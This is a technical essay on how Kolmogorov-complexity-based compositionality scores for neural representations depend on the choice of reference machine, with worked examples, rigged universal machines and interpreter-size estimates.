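# How compositionality scores based on Kolmogorov complexity depend on the reference machine

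## Compositionality scores, Kolmogorov complexity and the additive constant

A language is compositional when the meanings of a sentence's words and the way they are arranged determine the meaning of the sentence. Someone who knows the words "cow" and "beach" can understand "a cow on a beach" without having seen the phrase before. Many cognitive scientists believe that thought works in a similar way. Machine-learning researchers want neural networks to have the same property, because a network that builds its internal states from reusable parts should be better at handling new combinations of familiar things.

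A neural network's internal states are numbers. If we feed N images to a trained network and record one layer's activations for each image, we get a representation Z, which is a table with N rows, one vector per image. Researchers want a single number for how compositional Z is, so that they can compare layers, networks or whole languages. One family of scores compares the lengths of computer programs that print Z. But a program's length depends on the programming language, and nothing in the theory singles out one language as the right one.

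### Why the function must be simple

In *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality*, Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024) begin with the usual definition, on which the meaning of a complex expression depends only on its structure and the meanings of its constituents. They find several faults with this definition. It presupposes sentences, which a table of activations doesn't contain. It treats compositionality as all or nothing, although human languages are only largely compositional. It also places no restriction on the function from parts to wholes.

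An extreme case makes that last fault easy to see. If we draw a random vector for each sentence of a small language and store the pairs in a table, the sentence determines the vector, as the definition requires. But the vectors for "brown cow" and "white horse" don't help us predict the vector for "brown horse", so we have to look it up. Idioms are an everyday example, since nobody works out what "he kicked the bucket" means from the meanings of "kicked" and "bucket".

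A useful definition must therefore require the function to be *simple*, which means we need a measure of simplicity. Earlier measures of compositionality often assumed a particular form for the function, such as a linear or tree-shaped combination of word vectors. Elmoznino and colleagues wanted a measure that applies to any function, so they used Kolmogorov complexity.

### Kolmogorov complexity

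Let U be a machine that reads a string of bits as a program and either prints another string or runs forever. One can think of it as the interpreter of a programming language. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x on U is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x:

$$K_U(x) = \min\{|p| : U(p) = x\}.$$

A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it, while the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity near one million, because no program can do much better than contain the whole string. Conditional complexity, $K_U(x|y)$, is the length of the shortest program that prints x when the machine also receives y as input. If y resembles x, the program may only need to correct y in a few places. These definitions also apply to numbers, tables and functions, given a fixed way to write them as bits.

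No machine has the shortest program for every object. There are fewer than $2^n$ strings shorter than n bits, so fewer than $2^n$ objects can have a complexity below n. Shen (2015), in *Around Kolmogorov complexity*, notes that a machine can therefore give short descriptions to some strings only by leaving fewer for others. Choosing a machine therefore means choosing which objects to favour with short descriptions.

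Some machines are nonetheless nearly as good as any other on every string. A machine U is universal if for every machine V there is a fixed prefix v such that U, run on v followed by any program p, does exactly what V does on p. The prefix v is an interpreter for V, written for U. Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen (2025), in *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?*, trace this condition to Ray Solomonoff's work of 1964. They compare it with Andrei Kolmogorov's weaker condition of 1965, which requires only that U's shortest program for each string be at most a constant longer than V's. They prove that for the basic version of complexity the two conditions yield the same set of complexity functions, so insisting on the stronger condition does not narrow the choice of function.

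The invariance theorem follows directly. For any two universal machines U and V there is a number c such that, for every string x,

$$|K_U(x) - K_V(x)| \le c.$$

Shen compares the proof to a self-extracting archive, a file that carries its own decompression program in front of the compressed data. Putting an interpreter for V, written for U, in front of the shortest program for x on V gives a program for U that prints x. Hence $K_U(x) \le K_V(x) + |v|$, where |v| is the length of the interpreter. An interpreter for U written for V gives the corresponding inequality with U and V swapped, so c can be the length of the longer interpreter. Neither interpreter depends on x, so the same c works for every x. The same proof works for conditional complexity, with one constant for all pairs x and y. The smallest c that works for a given pair of machines is their translation constant.

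### What the theorem leaves open

The constant does not depend on the object, but it does depend on the pair of machines, and it can be arbitrarily large. Müller gives a short construction in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*. Suppose a million coin tosses produce a string s, and a second machine is built from an ordinary universal machine. Given the one-bit program 0, the second machine prints s. Given any program that begins with 1, it drops the 1 and runs the rest on the ordinary machine. The second machine is therefore universal, because it can run any of the ordinary machine's programs with a 1 added in front. The complexity of s is about a million bits on the ordinary machine but one bit on the second. With a billion coin tosses, the gap would be about a billion bits.

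The doctored machine can imitate the ordinary one with one extra bit, whereas the ordinary machine needs all of s to imitate the doctored one. Müller hoped to use this asymmetry to define which machines are natural, since contrived machines should turn up rarely if machines imitate each other at random. He proved that this random process never settles into a stable distribution over all machines, so the method fails. He also argued that any other attempt would meet the same obstacle, because one can always rename the objects that the strings describe, and there is no mathematical criterion for choosing one naming over another.

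The additive constant hardly matters in the theory of infinite sequences, because it becomes a vanishing share of the complexity as strings grow longer. For a finite set of representations, the theorem alone gives almost no information, because the differences between any two finite lists of numbers are always bounded by some constant. We need to know how large that constant is compared with the complexities, and the theorem does not specify this.

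The claim that one string is simpler than another has no meaning until the reference machine is fixed. Bauwens and colleagues remark that if people generally agreed on one programming language, "x is simpler than y" would have an objective, if somewhat arbitrary, meaning, but no such agreement exists. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes a tailor-made language in which a string of zeros is more complex than any other. Elmoznino and colleagues acknowledge the dependence on the language but reply that the concern is often overblown for reasonable languages.

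*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) lists the choice of universal machine among the field's outstanding problems, and notes that choosing one is equivalent to choosing an encoding scheme for the machines it simulates. Anyone who computes a compositionality score makes a similar choice. No algorithm computes K exactly, so people assign code lengths with a computable scheme instead, such as a grammar code or a trained neural network. This scheme replaces the reference machine and introduces its own biases. The invariance theorem doesn't cover most practical schemes, because they are not universal, so two of them may disagree by an amount that grows with the data.

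### Two-part codes

The scores rest on a standard way of compressing data, the two-part code. One first states a model, that is, a probability distribution over data items, and then states the data with the model's help. If both sender and receiver know the distribution p, a method called arithmetic coding can store an item x in about $-\log_2 p(x)$ bits, so that common items get short codes and rare items long ones. For a data set X with items $x_1, \dots, x_n$, this gives

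$$K(X) \le K(p) - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p(x_i),$$

apart from a small overhead for joining the pieces. Take 1,000 bits of which 900 are ones. Written out plainly they cost 1,000 bits. Under a model in which each bit is a one with probability 0.9 they cost about 469 bits, plus the few bits needed to state the model. A more elaborate model might fit the data better and still lose, because it costs more to write down. The best two-part code strikes the balance between the two costs.

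### The program for Z and the two scores

Elmoznino and colleagues apply this idea twice, once to the parts and once to the vectors rebuilt from them. They assume that the shortest program for a compositional representation does four things:

- It states a distribution $p_w$ over sentences, at a cost of $K(p_w)$ bits. A sentence is a sequence of discrete symbols, and need not belong to any human language.
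- It states the actual sentences W, one for each row of Z, at a cost of $K(W|p_w)$.
- It states a function f, the semantics, which turns a sentence into a vector. This costs $K(f)$.
- It corrects whatever errors f makes, at a cost of $K(Z|W,f)$.

The correction works through probabilities as well. For each sentence, f supplies the mean and spread of a bell curve in vector space, and the true vector costs more bits the less probable it is under that curve. Since an exact real number would need infinitely many bits, the program stores Z to finite precision. The complexity of Z is then the smallest total that any choice of distribution, sentences and semantics can reach:

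$$K(Z) = \min_{p_w,\,W,\,f}\; \big[K(p_w) + K(W|p_w) + K(f) + K(Z|W,f)\big].$$

It helps to group the terms. Call the bits spent on the sentences and their distribution the parts cost, $P = K(p_w) + K(W|p_w)$. Call the bits spent on the semantics and its errors the rebuilding cost, $Q = K(f) + K(Z|W,f)$. The intrinsic score divides the complexity of the representation by its complexity for someone who already has the sentences:

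$$C(Z) = \frac{K(Z)}{K(Z|W)} = \frac{P+Q}{Q} = 1 + \frac{P}{Q}.$$

$K(Z|W)$ equals Q up to logarithmic terms. Given W, a program can skip the bits that describe the parts, so it needs at most Q further bits to produce Z. If far fewer were enough, the full program could produce Z from W the same way and would not have been the shortest. The argument is exact only up to logarithmic terms because, as Shen proves, the complexity of a pair equals the complexity of one member plus the conditional complexity of the other only to that precision. Elmoznino and colleagues omit these terms.

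The score 1 + P/Q is 1 when the sentences take up none of the program, 2 when they take up half, and 10 when they take up nine tenths. A representation that is the same vector in every row scores close to 1, because there is nothing for sentences to express. A smooth, continuous cloud of vectors also scores low, because discrete symbols describe it badly and the corrections make Q large. Needlessly long sentences can't raise the score, because the sentences must belong to the shortest program and padding would lengthen it.

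Often the sentences come from outside. A researcher may have English captions and the vectors that a network computes from them, and may ask how compositional the relation between the two is. For this case Elmoznino and colleagues define the language-system score,

$$C^L(Z) = \frac{K(Z)}{K(Z|W^L)},$$

in which $W^L$ stands for the given sentences. The denominator again consists of a semantics and its corrections, now for those sentences. If the sentences are no help in describing Z, the score is about 1. It does not in general equal one plus a parts cost over a rebuilding cost, because the shortest program for Z need not mention the given sentences at all, and they may contain a good deal that has no bearing on Z.

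Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2025) have since presented the definition in a peer-reviewed paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, *Towards a Formal Theory of Representational Compositionality*, and tested it on real data and synthetic representations.

### A lookup table and joined word vectors

Elmoznino and colleagues show how sharply the score separates an arbitrary semantics from a simple one by comparing the lookup table with a semantics that gives each word a vector and joins the vectors end to end. With a vocabulary of V words and sentences of M words, the lookup table needs $V^M$ entries, one per sentence. The joined version needs only V entries, one per word, plus a line or two of code to join the vectors.

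An example with invented numbers shows the size of the effect. Suppose a language has 10 words and every sentence has 3 words, which gives 1,000 possible sentences, and each vector in Z has 30 numbers of 8 bits each. The lookup table then takes 1,000 × 30 × 8 = 240,000 bits. In the joined version, each word has a vector of 10 numbers, so the word vectors take 10 × 10 × 8 = 800 bits. Suppose also that Z has 10,000 rows, that the sentences are equally probable, and that both semantics reproduce their vectors without error. Each sentence takes $\log_2 1000$, or about 9.97 bits, so encoding the sentences for all the rows takes about 99,700 bits in both cases. The few bits for the distribution and the joining code make little difference.

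| | Lookup table | Joined word vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Parts cost P (bits) | 99,700 | 99,700 |
| Rebuilding cost Q (bits) | 240,000 | 800 |
| Score 1 + P/Q | 1.4 | 126 |

The two representations are equally expressive, and the whole difference in score comes from the semantics. The score also depends on the number of rows. With ten times as many, the lookup table would score about 5.2, because the program contains the table only once, however often it is used. If the semantics makes errors, Q also grows with the number of rows, which weakens this effect.

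### From differences to ratios

The invariance theorem limits how far a complexity can move, and a score is a ratio of complexities. The same shift in bits can do very different things to different ratios. Take the language-system score, where the sentences stay fixed, and let c be large enough to cover both the plain and the conditional complexities. On the new machine the score must lie between

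$$\frac{K(Z) - c}{K(Z|W^L) + c} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{K(Z) + c}{K(Z|W^L) - c},$$

provided that $K(Z|W^L)$ exceeds c. If it does not, the theorem sets no upper limit on the score at all.

Suppose that the sentences in the example above are given and that c is 300 bits. The lookup table's score can then vary only between 1.41 and 1.42, while the score of the joined word vectors can vary from about 91 to about 202. The effect depends on the size of c relative to the denominator, and a simple semantics produces a small denominator. This is awkward because it makes the scores least stable in the clearest cases of compositionality. A large Z can make them stable again. If Z has 10,000 rows of 500 numbers and each number needs even one bit of correction, the denominator is above five million bits, and a change of 300 bits barely changes the score.

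The intrinsic score is even less robust to a change of machine, because its sentences are part of the shortest program, and a new machine may have a different shortest program with different sentences. The theorem keeps the total P + Q within c of its old value but doesn't fix how that total is divided between P and Q.

Changing the language can also change how representations rank, even when it adds the same number of bits to each one's complexity. Suppose representation A has P = 1,000 and Q = 100, which gives a score of 11, and B has P = 5,000 and Q = 550, which gives about 10.1. Now suppose the new language lacks an instruction that both semantics use, so each program needs 50 extra bits to define it. A's score falls to about 7.7 and B's to about 9.3, which puts B ahead even though A is still the simpler object.

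For any finite set of representations, we therefore need to ask how much their scores can change when the reference machine or coding scheme changes, and whether their ranking changes too. A score can change a lot without affecting the ranking, but a shift of a few bits can reverse the order of two close scores. Both answers depend on which machines and coding schemes we allow.

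## A universal machine built to produce any ranking

For any finite list of different representations $Z_1, \dots, Z_m$, each with its own given sentences $W_1, \dots, W_m$, and any ordering of that list, there is a universal machine that puts their language-system scores in that order. The machine is easy to build by extending the trick in Müller's example, where a modified machine printed one long random string from a one-bit program.

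### Building the machine

Start with an ordinary universal machine U, which takes a program and an input. The new machine V treats its programs as follows:

- If the program begins with k zeros, V drops the zeros and runs the rest on U with the same input.
- If the program is a codeword in V's table and the input matches the entry, V prints the representation stored there.
- On anything else, V runs forever.

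The table has two entries for each pair. With the first, the machine prints $Z_i$ from a codeword of $a_i$ bits when there is no input. With the second, it prints $Z_i$ from a codeword of $b_i$ bits when the input is $W_i$. We can choose these lengths freely, as long as two representations never share a codeword for the same input and no codeword begins with k zeros. Starting every codeword with a 1 satisfies the second condition.

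V is still universal. When machines also take an input, as in *Some properties of antistochastic strings* (2014), the same fixed prefix must work for every input. If U imitates some machine after the prefix v, then V imitates it after k zeros followed by v. A machine universal in this sense is also universal for unconditional complexity when the input is empty, as *Limit on the computational power of C-random strings* (2026) notes, so V can be used for both halves of the score.

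V adds k bits to each of U's programs, however long the program is, so the invariance theorem holds for V. The ability to simulate every other machine would not be enough to guarantee this. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives the example of a machine that reads the simulated program in unary, as a row of ones. It can simulate any machine, but a 20-bit program may become a row of a million ones, so no fixed constant bounds the added length and the theorem fails.

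Now let k be larger than every $a_i$ and $b_i$. A program that goes through U has at least k bits, so the codewords are the shortest programs for the representations in the table:

$$K_V(Z_i) = a_i, \qquad K_V(Z_i|W_i) = b_i, \qquad C^L_V(Z_i) = \frac{a_i}{b_i}.$$

We can produce any chosen order by setting every $b_i$ to the same length ℓ and giving the representation ranked r-th from the bottom a codeword of rℓ bits, so that its score is r. Other lengths can produce any list of positive fractions as scores. When we compare two languages for the same Z, both entries must have the same a, so we vary b instead.

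The zeros free up short programs. Shen describes a milder way to rig a machine, by taking a program on which U runs forever and making it print some complex string. This lowers the complexity of that string without changing any others, and one can do it for any finite number of strings. But this method can only lower complexities, and it can only use programs on which U runs forever.

### Three representations in reverse order

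The lookup table and the joined word vectors each have 10,000 rows. We can add a third representation of the same size whose numbers all come from coin tosses. It has 10,000 × 30 × 8 = 2,400,000 bits, and the sentences don't help describe it, so its score on an ordinary machine is about 1. To reverse the ranking, we set k to 13 and choose codewords of 4, 8 and 12 bits.

| | K(Z) and K(Z\|W) on U | Score on U | a and b on V | Score on V |
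|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joined word vectors | 100,500 and 800 | 126 | 4 and 4 | 1 |
| Lookup table | 339,700 and 240,000 | 1.4 | 8 and 4 | 2 |
| Random vectors | 2,400,000 and 2,400,000 | 1 | 12 and 4 | 3 |

The random vectors are now the most compositional of the three. Exchanging the values of a gives the other five orders, so no strict ranking of two or more different representations holds on all universal machines. Anyone who claims that one representation is more compositional than another must therefore restrict the choice of machine, at least implicitly.

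### What happens to the intrinsic score

The intrinsic score takes its sentences from the shortest program for Z. On V, that program is a codeword, which contains neither sentences nor a semantics. If we read the definition literally, the parts term is then zero and every representation in the table scores 1, so the table now produces a tie instead of the new order it produced before.

Elmoznino and colleagues, however, assume that the shortest program has the four parts described earlier, and they minimise only over programs of that form. On this reading, a codeword for the whole of Z doesn't count. They accept that their estimate of K(Z) may be far above the true complexity if the assumption is wrong, but they think this does little harm because a high estimate would reveal a representation without symbolic structure.

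We can instead use the table to set the lengths of the four parts. For each representation $Z_i$, the table has one codeword for a distribution, one for sentences given that distribution, one for a semantics, and one for $Z_i$ given those sentences and that semantics. If the sentences differ between representations and k is larger than the four lengths combined, any other description of $Z_i$ includes a part that goes through U, and that part alone is longer than the four codewords together. Codewords of 20, 20, 10 and 10 bits give P = 40 and Q = 20, so the score is 3. Other lengths can give the intrinsic score any rational value above 1. The sentences can be unrelated to $Z_i$, even gibberish, because the last table entry stores $Z_i$ outright.

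### Earlier rigged machines

Tricks of this kind are well known for single strings. Romano, Sigman and Figueira (2013) point out in *LT²C²* that for any given sequence there is a machine on which it has minimal complexity, which they regard as a fundamental problem for short sequences. Jean-Paul Delahaye and Hector Zenil note in *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* that if one string is simpler than another, one can construct a universal machine that reverses the relation.

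One example is a machine built to produce a string of n zeros much less often than any other string of n bits. A universal machine fed random programs prints a string s with a probability of roughly $2^{-K(s)}$, so a string that rarely appears has a high complexity. On this machine, the string of zeros is therefore more complex than any other string of its length.

Delahaye and Zenil do not specify the machine, but the construction above gives one for any fixed n. A program made of a 1 followed by n bits prints those n bits, unless they are all zeros. A program made of n + 1 zeros followed by a program for U prints whatever U prints for that program. Every n-bit string except the string of zeros then has a complexity of at most n + 1, and the string of zeros has a higher one.

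The closest parallel to a rigged score comes from the theory of intelligent agents. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by its average reward over all computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones. Which environments count as simpler again depends on the reference machine. They concede that the relative intelligence of agents can change with the machine, but predict that switching from one simple machine to another will have a minor effect for highly capable agents.

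Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how badly scores can be distorted when the reference machine isn't simple. They considered AIXI, a theoretical agent that by construction gets the highest possible score on its own reference machine. They defined an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward forever, then gave this environment nearly all the weight in the score. Under this weighting, AIXI scores as close to 0 as one likes, while agents that start with any other action score close to 1. They also proved that for any computable way of behaving, including doing nothing, some universal weighting gives it a score arbitrarily close to the highest possible.

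This rigging needs far fewer extra bits than ours. Leaving a weight of 0.001 for the ordinary environments amounts to adding about ten bits to each of their programs, because a program's weight halves with each added bit. A compositionality score is a ratio of lengths, so ten bits matter only if those lengths are small.

### What the rigging costs

On V, everything outside the table becomes exactly k bits more complex than on U, while the complexity of $Z_i$ changes from $K_U(Z_i)$ to $a_i$. The translation constant between the two machines is therefore the largest of k, $K_U(Z_i) - a_i$ and $K_U(Z_i|W_i) - b_i$. In the example above, it is 2,399,996 bits, which is the value of $K_U(Z_i|W_i) - b_i$ for the random vectors. The constant is this large because we have built practically all of the data into V.

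Longer codewords don't help much. The recipe requires k to exceed every $a_i$, so the constant is larger than $a_i$, and it is also at least $K_U(Z_i) - a_i$. These two bounds add up to $K_U(Z_i)$, so the constant is always at least half of $K_U(Z_i)$.

The extra bits need not come from a long table. The machine that disfavours the string of zeros follows a short rule, so U can imitate it with a short interpreter, but it needs n + 1 extra bits to imitate U. Leike and Hutter found the same asymmetry in another of their machines, which adds m bits to every program so that all behaviour looks equally good for m steps. The ordinary machine can imitate this one using little more than a description of the ordinary machine and the number m, but imitating the ordinary machine on this one takes m bits. A short description therefore doesn't guarantee that a machine is harmless.

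The construction gives no reason to think that the machines people would actually use produce different rankings. It works only because V is so far from U, and the distance is enormous for large representations. Any limit on this distance restricts what rigging can do, even without excluding such machines as unreasonable or averaging over many small machines. But the distance has to be measured from some chosen machine. Leike and Hutter raise this objection to requiring short interpreters in both directions, because the requirement only passes the choice on to another reference machine.

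### When two representations keep their order

Let $n_i = K_U(Z_i)$ and $d_i = K_U(Z_i|W_i)$ be the numerator and denominator of the score on U. If a new machine differs from U by at most c bits on each term, and $c < d_i$, then by the bound from the last section the new score lies between $(n_i - c)/(d_i + c)$ and $(n_i + c)/(d_i - c)$.

This interval can't be narrowed without knowing more about the machine. One machine puts c zeros in front of U's programs and adds a single codeword of $d_i - c$ bits that prints $Z_i$ from $W_i$. The denominator falls by c and the numerator rises by c, so the score is exactly at the upper end. If c is below $n_i$, a second machine can use the same zeros but instead add a single codeword of $n_i - c$ bits that prints $Z_i$ without input, which puts the score at the lower end. Both machines are universal and have a translation constant of exactly c.

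Now suppose that $Z_1$ has a higher score than $Z_2$ on U. The order is certain to survive if the lowest possible score of $Z_1$ is still above the highest possible score of $Z_2$:

$$\frac{n_1 - c}{d_1 + c} > \frac{n_2 + c}{d_2 - c}.$$

When we multiply this out, the terms in $c^2$ cancel, and what remains is a simple limit on c:

$$c < \frac{n_1 d_2 - n_2 d_1}{n_1 + n_2 + d_1 + d_2}.$$

Any c that satisfies this is below $d_2$, so we don't need to check that separately. If c reaches the limit, some universal machine within c bits of U ties the two scores or reverses their order. We can build it with one codeword that lowers $n_1$ and another that lowers $d_2$, and use a prefix of c zeros to raise the other two terms. For two languages that describe the same Z, the numerators are equal on every machine, and the order stays the same as long as the denominators differ by more than 2c.

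The limit on c grows in proportion to the four complexities, so doubling all of them doubles the limit. A longer list keeps its whole ranking if every pair of neighbours passes the test.

The joined word vectors and the lookup table pass easily. Their limit is

$$\frac{100{,}500 \times 240{,}000 - 339{,}700 \times 800}{681{,}000} \approx 35{,}019 \text{ bits},$$

or a little over four kilobytes. The 300-bit change considered earlier can move the score of the joined word vectors a good deal, but it can't bring that score anywhere near the lookup table's 1.4. The score is unstable and the ranking is robust. For the lookup table and the random vectors the limit is about 44,500 bits, so the ranking of all three holds on every machine within 35,019 bits of U.

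The ranking of the two small representations from the end of the last section can reverse at almost any realistic distance between reference machines. Suppose their sentences are given. A has a K(Z) of 1,100 bits and a K(Z|W) of 100, for a score of 11, and B has 5,550 and 550, for a score of about 10.1. The ranking is guaranteed to hold only if the machines differ by less than 50,000/7,300, or just under 7 bits. On a machine that differs by 7 bits in the least favourable way, A scores 1,093/107, or about 10.21, and B scores 5,557/543, or about 10.23.

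This pair can change order without a machine built to lower one term and raise another, so it isn't enough to object that real programming languages aren't built that way. We have already seen the order change when every term grew by 50 bits, and 13 bits are enough. The joined word vectors, by contrast, stay ahead of the lookup table under any uniform increase. Both need 99,700 bits for their parts, so adding t bits to every term makes their scores 1 + 99,700/(800 + t) and 1 + 99,700/(240,000 + t), and the first is always larger.

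## Ordinary programming languages and the size of the constant

Nobody would measure complexity on a machine with a table of codewords for the representations being compared. Elmoznino and colleagues concede that a primitive (a built-in instruction) for an object makes its complexity trivially small, but they see little danger in ordinary languages. The invariance theorem applies to any two Turing-complete languages, meaning languages that can express every possible computation. They argue further that the translation constant is relatively small if neither language has primitives made for particular objects, so the choice between the two has little effect.

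They give no figure for the constant. One can find out whether it is small for a given pair of languages by writing the interpreters and counting their bits.

### Interpreters of a few hundred bits

*Binary Lambda Calculus and Combinatory Logic* (Tromp, 2006) does this for two of the smallest known languages. In lambda calculus, a program can only define functions, apply them and refer to their variables. Tromp writes a definition as 00, an application as 01, and a variable as a row of ones followed by a zero. Combinatory logic has no variables and builds every program from two fixed functions. For comparison, Tromp gives the sizes of a Brainfuck interpreter and of the universal Turing machine in Roger Penrose's book *The Emperor's New Mind*. Brainfuck is a language of eight instructions that move along a tape and change its cells. Tromp's 2024 web page, *Binary Lambda Calculus*, adds a Brainfuck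 interpreter written in a version of lambda calculus that reads bytes.

| Interpreter for | Written in | Length (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Combinatory logic | Lambda calculus | 124 |
| Lambda calculus | Lambda calculus | 210 |
| Combinatory logic | Combinatory logic | 263 |
| Lambda calculus | Combinatory logic | 617 |
| Brainfuck | Lambda calculus (bytes) | 829 |
| Brainfuck | Brainfuck | 1,269 |
| Turing machines | Turing machine code | 5,495 |

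The rows with two different languages each bound a translation constant, but in one direction only. The translation constant from a language to itself is zero, so an interpreter written in the language it interprets only shows how compactly that language can describe an interpreter.

The 829-bit Brainfuck interpreter, for instance, guarantees that any object needs at most 829 more bits in lambda calculus than in Brainfuck. It sets no limit in the other direction, so an object that is simple in lambda calculus might still need a very long Brainfuck program. Setting that limit would require a lambda calculus interpreter written in Brainfuck, which Tromp leaves as an exercise for "die-hard Brainfuck programmers".

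Tromp proves that complexity in lambda calculus is at most 130 bits above complexity in combinatory logic (the interpreter needs six more bits to become a complete machine). He states without proof that complexity in combinatory logic is at most 617 bits, or about 77 bytes, above complexity in lambda calculus. One table row of 500 8-bit activations takes 4,000 bits, so the whole table's complexities in the two languages differ by less than the size of one row.

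We can put these figures into the example of the joined word vectors and the lookup table. Suppose we measured their complexities in lambda calculus and now move to combinatory logic. Each complexity can fall by at most 130 bits and rise by at most 617. The score of the joined word vectors, which was 126, must then lie between

$$\frac{100{,}500 - 130}{800 + 617} \approx 71 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{100{,}500 + 617}{800 - 130} \approx 151.$$

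If we knew only that the difference was at most 617 bits in either direction, the upper limit would be 553. The lookup table's score hardly changes, and 617 bits is far below the 35,019 needed before the ranking could change.

This is good evidence for Elmoznino and colleagues' argument, at least for large representations whose scores are far apart. It doesn't extend to the small pair A and B from the earlier sections, because their ranking is safe only if the constant is below 7 bits, and even the shortest interpreter in the table is far longer than that.

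### Chaitin's LISP programs

Gregory Chaitin, one of the founders of the theory, measured program lengths in his own version of LISP, a language that represents both programs and data as lists. Tromp compares one of Chaitin's programs with his own program for the same task, though he doesn't give the length of a LISP interpreter. Each man wrote his program to prove that the complexity of a pair is at most the complexity of one member, plus the complexity of the other given the shortest program for the first, plus a constant. In each proof, the constant is the length of the program he wrote.

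Chaitin's program took 2,872 bits. Tromp's took 2,288, even though he had to build an evaluator, which Chaitin's LISP has as a primitive. Chaitin also wrote a 2,104-bit version by adding one more primitive to his language. That primitive shortened the program by 768 bits, more than the length of the whole 617-bit interpreter.

On his later web page, Tromp gives a constant of 657 bits for the same inequality. He had slightly changed the definition of complexity, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the fall from 2,288 to 657 still suggests that the constants in the table may be too high. The length of a program that somebody has written is only an upper bound on the length of the shortest one. For the same reason, the programmer's skill can matter more than the choice of language when we estimate the complexity of a representation by hand.

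### What "reasonable" has to exclude

Turing-completeness alone does not guarantee that the constant exists, as we saw with the machine that reads its programs in unary. Ordinary languages can also fail, though less severely. Tromp points out that his universal machines, which read a program followed by raw binary data, are universal precisely because a program can contain any data. If a language's source code is plain text limited to the 95 printable ASCII characters, and we count 8 bits for each, a character can carry at most 6.57 bits of information. Random data then takes about 22% more space than in Tromp's languages, and the difference grows with the amount of data. For the table of random vectors, the difference is more than 500,000 bits.

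If raw data makes up most of both K(Z) and K(Z|W), this hardly changes the score, which is their ratio, because both grow by about the same percentage.

The ban on primitives made for particular objects clearly rules out the machine with the table of codewords, but it is less clear whether it rules out general-purpose libraries. Suppose a language comes with vectors for 50,000 English words, each with 300 numbers of 16 bits. Nobody made this library for the representation we want to score, but if the representation uses these vectors, its semantics becomes up to 240 million bits shorter. The semantics of a representation with equally good vectors of its own does not become shorter. To keep the constant small, we have to exclude large stores of data as well as primitives made for particular objects.

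We could instead require short interpreters in both directions. Tromp recounts that Leonid Levin, who worked on this problem in the 1970s, wanted a complexity measure that differs from other natural measures by at most a few hundred bits. This requirement would exclude the language with the library but still leave many others, and Leike and Hutter's objection to such tests also applies.

The right primitives also depend on what one wants to measure. Romano and colleagues designed a language to describe the patterns in short sequences that people produce when they try to be random. They wanted it to capture only patterns that people can recognise, so it had to pick up repetitions but not the binary digits of π. They gave up Turing-completeness to make complexity computable. This suited their purpose, but an interpreter for a universal language can't be written in a language that isn't Turing-complete,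 so the complexities their language assigns can exceed those of a universal language by any amount.

### Two semantics in an array language and a tree language

Two languages that pass all of these tests can still rank representations differently. Suppose both have the usual instructions for definitions, conditions and pairs, an instruction `vec` that looks up a word's vector, and an instruction `mean` that averages two vectors number by number. One of them, the array language, also has `vecs`, which looks up the vectors for all the words of a sentence, and `join`, which puts vectors end to end. The other, the tree language, instead has `fold`, which combines the two branches at each fork of a tree, working from the bottom up. Numerical programmers routinely use instructions like `join`, and functional programmers routinely use instructions like `fold`.

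We compare two semantics. One joins the vectors of the words in a sentence. The other treats the sentence as a tree and averages the vectors of the two branches at each fork, so "(old men) and women" and "old (men and women)" get different vectors. The sentences vary in length and shape, so a program can't just list the steps for one fixed pattern.

In the array language, joining takes three symbols:

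`join (vecs s)`

Averaging needs a definition that calls itself, which brings the total to 17 symbols:

`def f t = if (leaf t) (vec t) (mean (f (left t)) (f (right t)))`
`f s`

In the tree language, averaging takes four symbols:

`fold mean vec s`

Joining now needs the definition, for a total of 19 symbols:

`def append a b = if (empty a) b (pair (left a) (append (right a) b))`
`fold append vec s`

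Suppose each symbol takes 5 bits and punctuation takes none. Assume also that each semantics has word vectors of 800 bits and makes no errors, and that encoding the parts takes 100,000 bits for both representations in both languages. These programs may not be the shortest possible, but they show the effect.

| | Q in array language | Score | Q in tree language | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joining | 815 | 124 | 895 | 113 |
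| Averaging | 885 | 114 | 820 | 123 |

The ranking reverses even though no instruction in either language refers to either representation and the two languages are very close. A general definition of `fold` in the array language takes 21 symbols, or 105 bits, which is shorter than any interpreter in Tromp's table.

The reversal requires the two sets of word vectors to be nearly the same size in bits. If those for joining take 70 bits more, the scores tie in the array language, and with any larger difference averaging scores better in both languages. If they take more than 75 bits less, joining scores better in both. Either margin is about the size of nine 8-bit numbers. Careful experiments are likely to meet this condition, because they give both ways of combining words the same vocabulary and vector size. The programs then differ only in their code, which is the part that depends most on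 the language's primitives.

Larger vocabularies make the reversal less important but don't prevent it. With 10,000 words and 100 numbers per word, the vectors take eight million bits, and the two scores differ by about one part in 100,000, which is too small a difference to draw conclusions from. How much the reversal matters in practice depends on the size of K(f) in actual experiments.

### The search for a preferred machine

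If mathematics could single out one machine, or assign each machine a weight, we wouldn't have to argue about which languages are reasonable. Müller hoped to get such weights from a random process in which machines simulate one another. After a universal machine has read the first few bits of its input, it behaves on the rest like some other machine. We can take a random walk through the universal machines by feeding in one random bit at a time, always staying on paths that lead to universal machines. If the walk spent a fixed share of its time at each machine in the long run, that share could be the machine's weight. The complexity of a string would then follow from a weighted average over all machines.

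Müller's doctored machine, which stores a million coin tosses, should get a tiny weight because the walk leaves it in one step and almost never returns.

Unfortunately, the walk can get lost. Müller constructed an endless series of universal machines in which the i-th machine reads i bits. If all of them are zeros, it turns into an ordinary universal machine, and otherwise it turns into the next machine in the series. The walk escapes from the first machine with probability 1/2, from the second with probability 1/4, from the third with probability 1/8, and so on. The probability that it never escapes is

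$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{3}{4} \times \tfrac{7}{8} \times \cdots \approx 0.29.$$

A walk that can disappear like this has no stable long-run shares, so the weights don't exist.

The method can work if the set of machines is restricted. In Müller's example, every machine in the set goes back to a chosen universal machine whenever a chosen string of bits appears in its input. The walk then keeps returning to that machine, and the weights exist. But they depend on the choice of machine and string, which brings back the arbitrariness the method was meant to remove.

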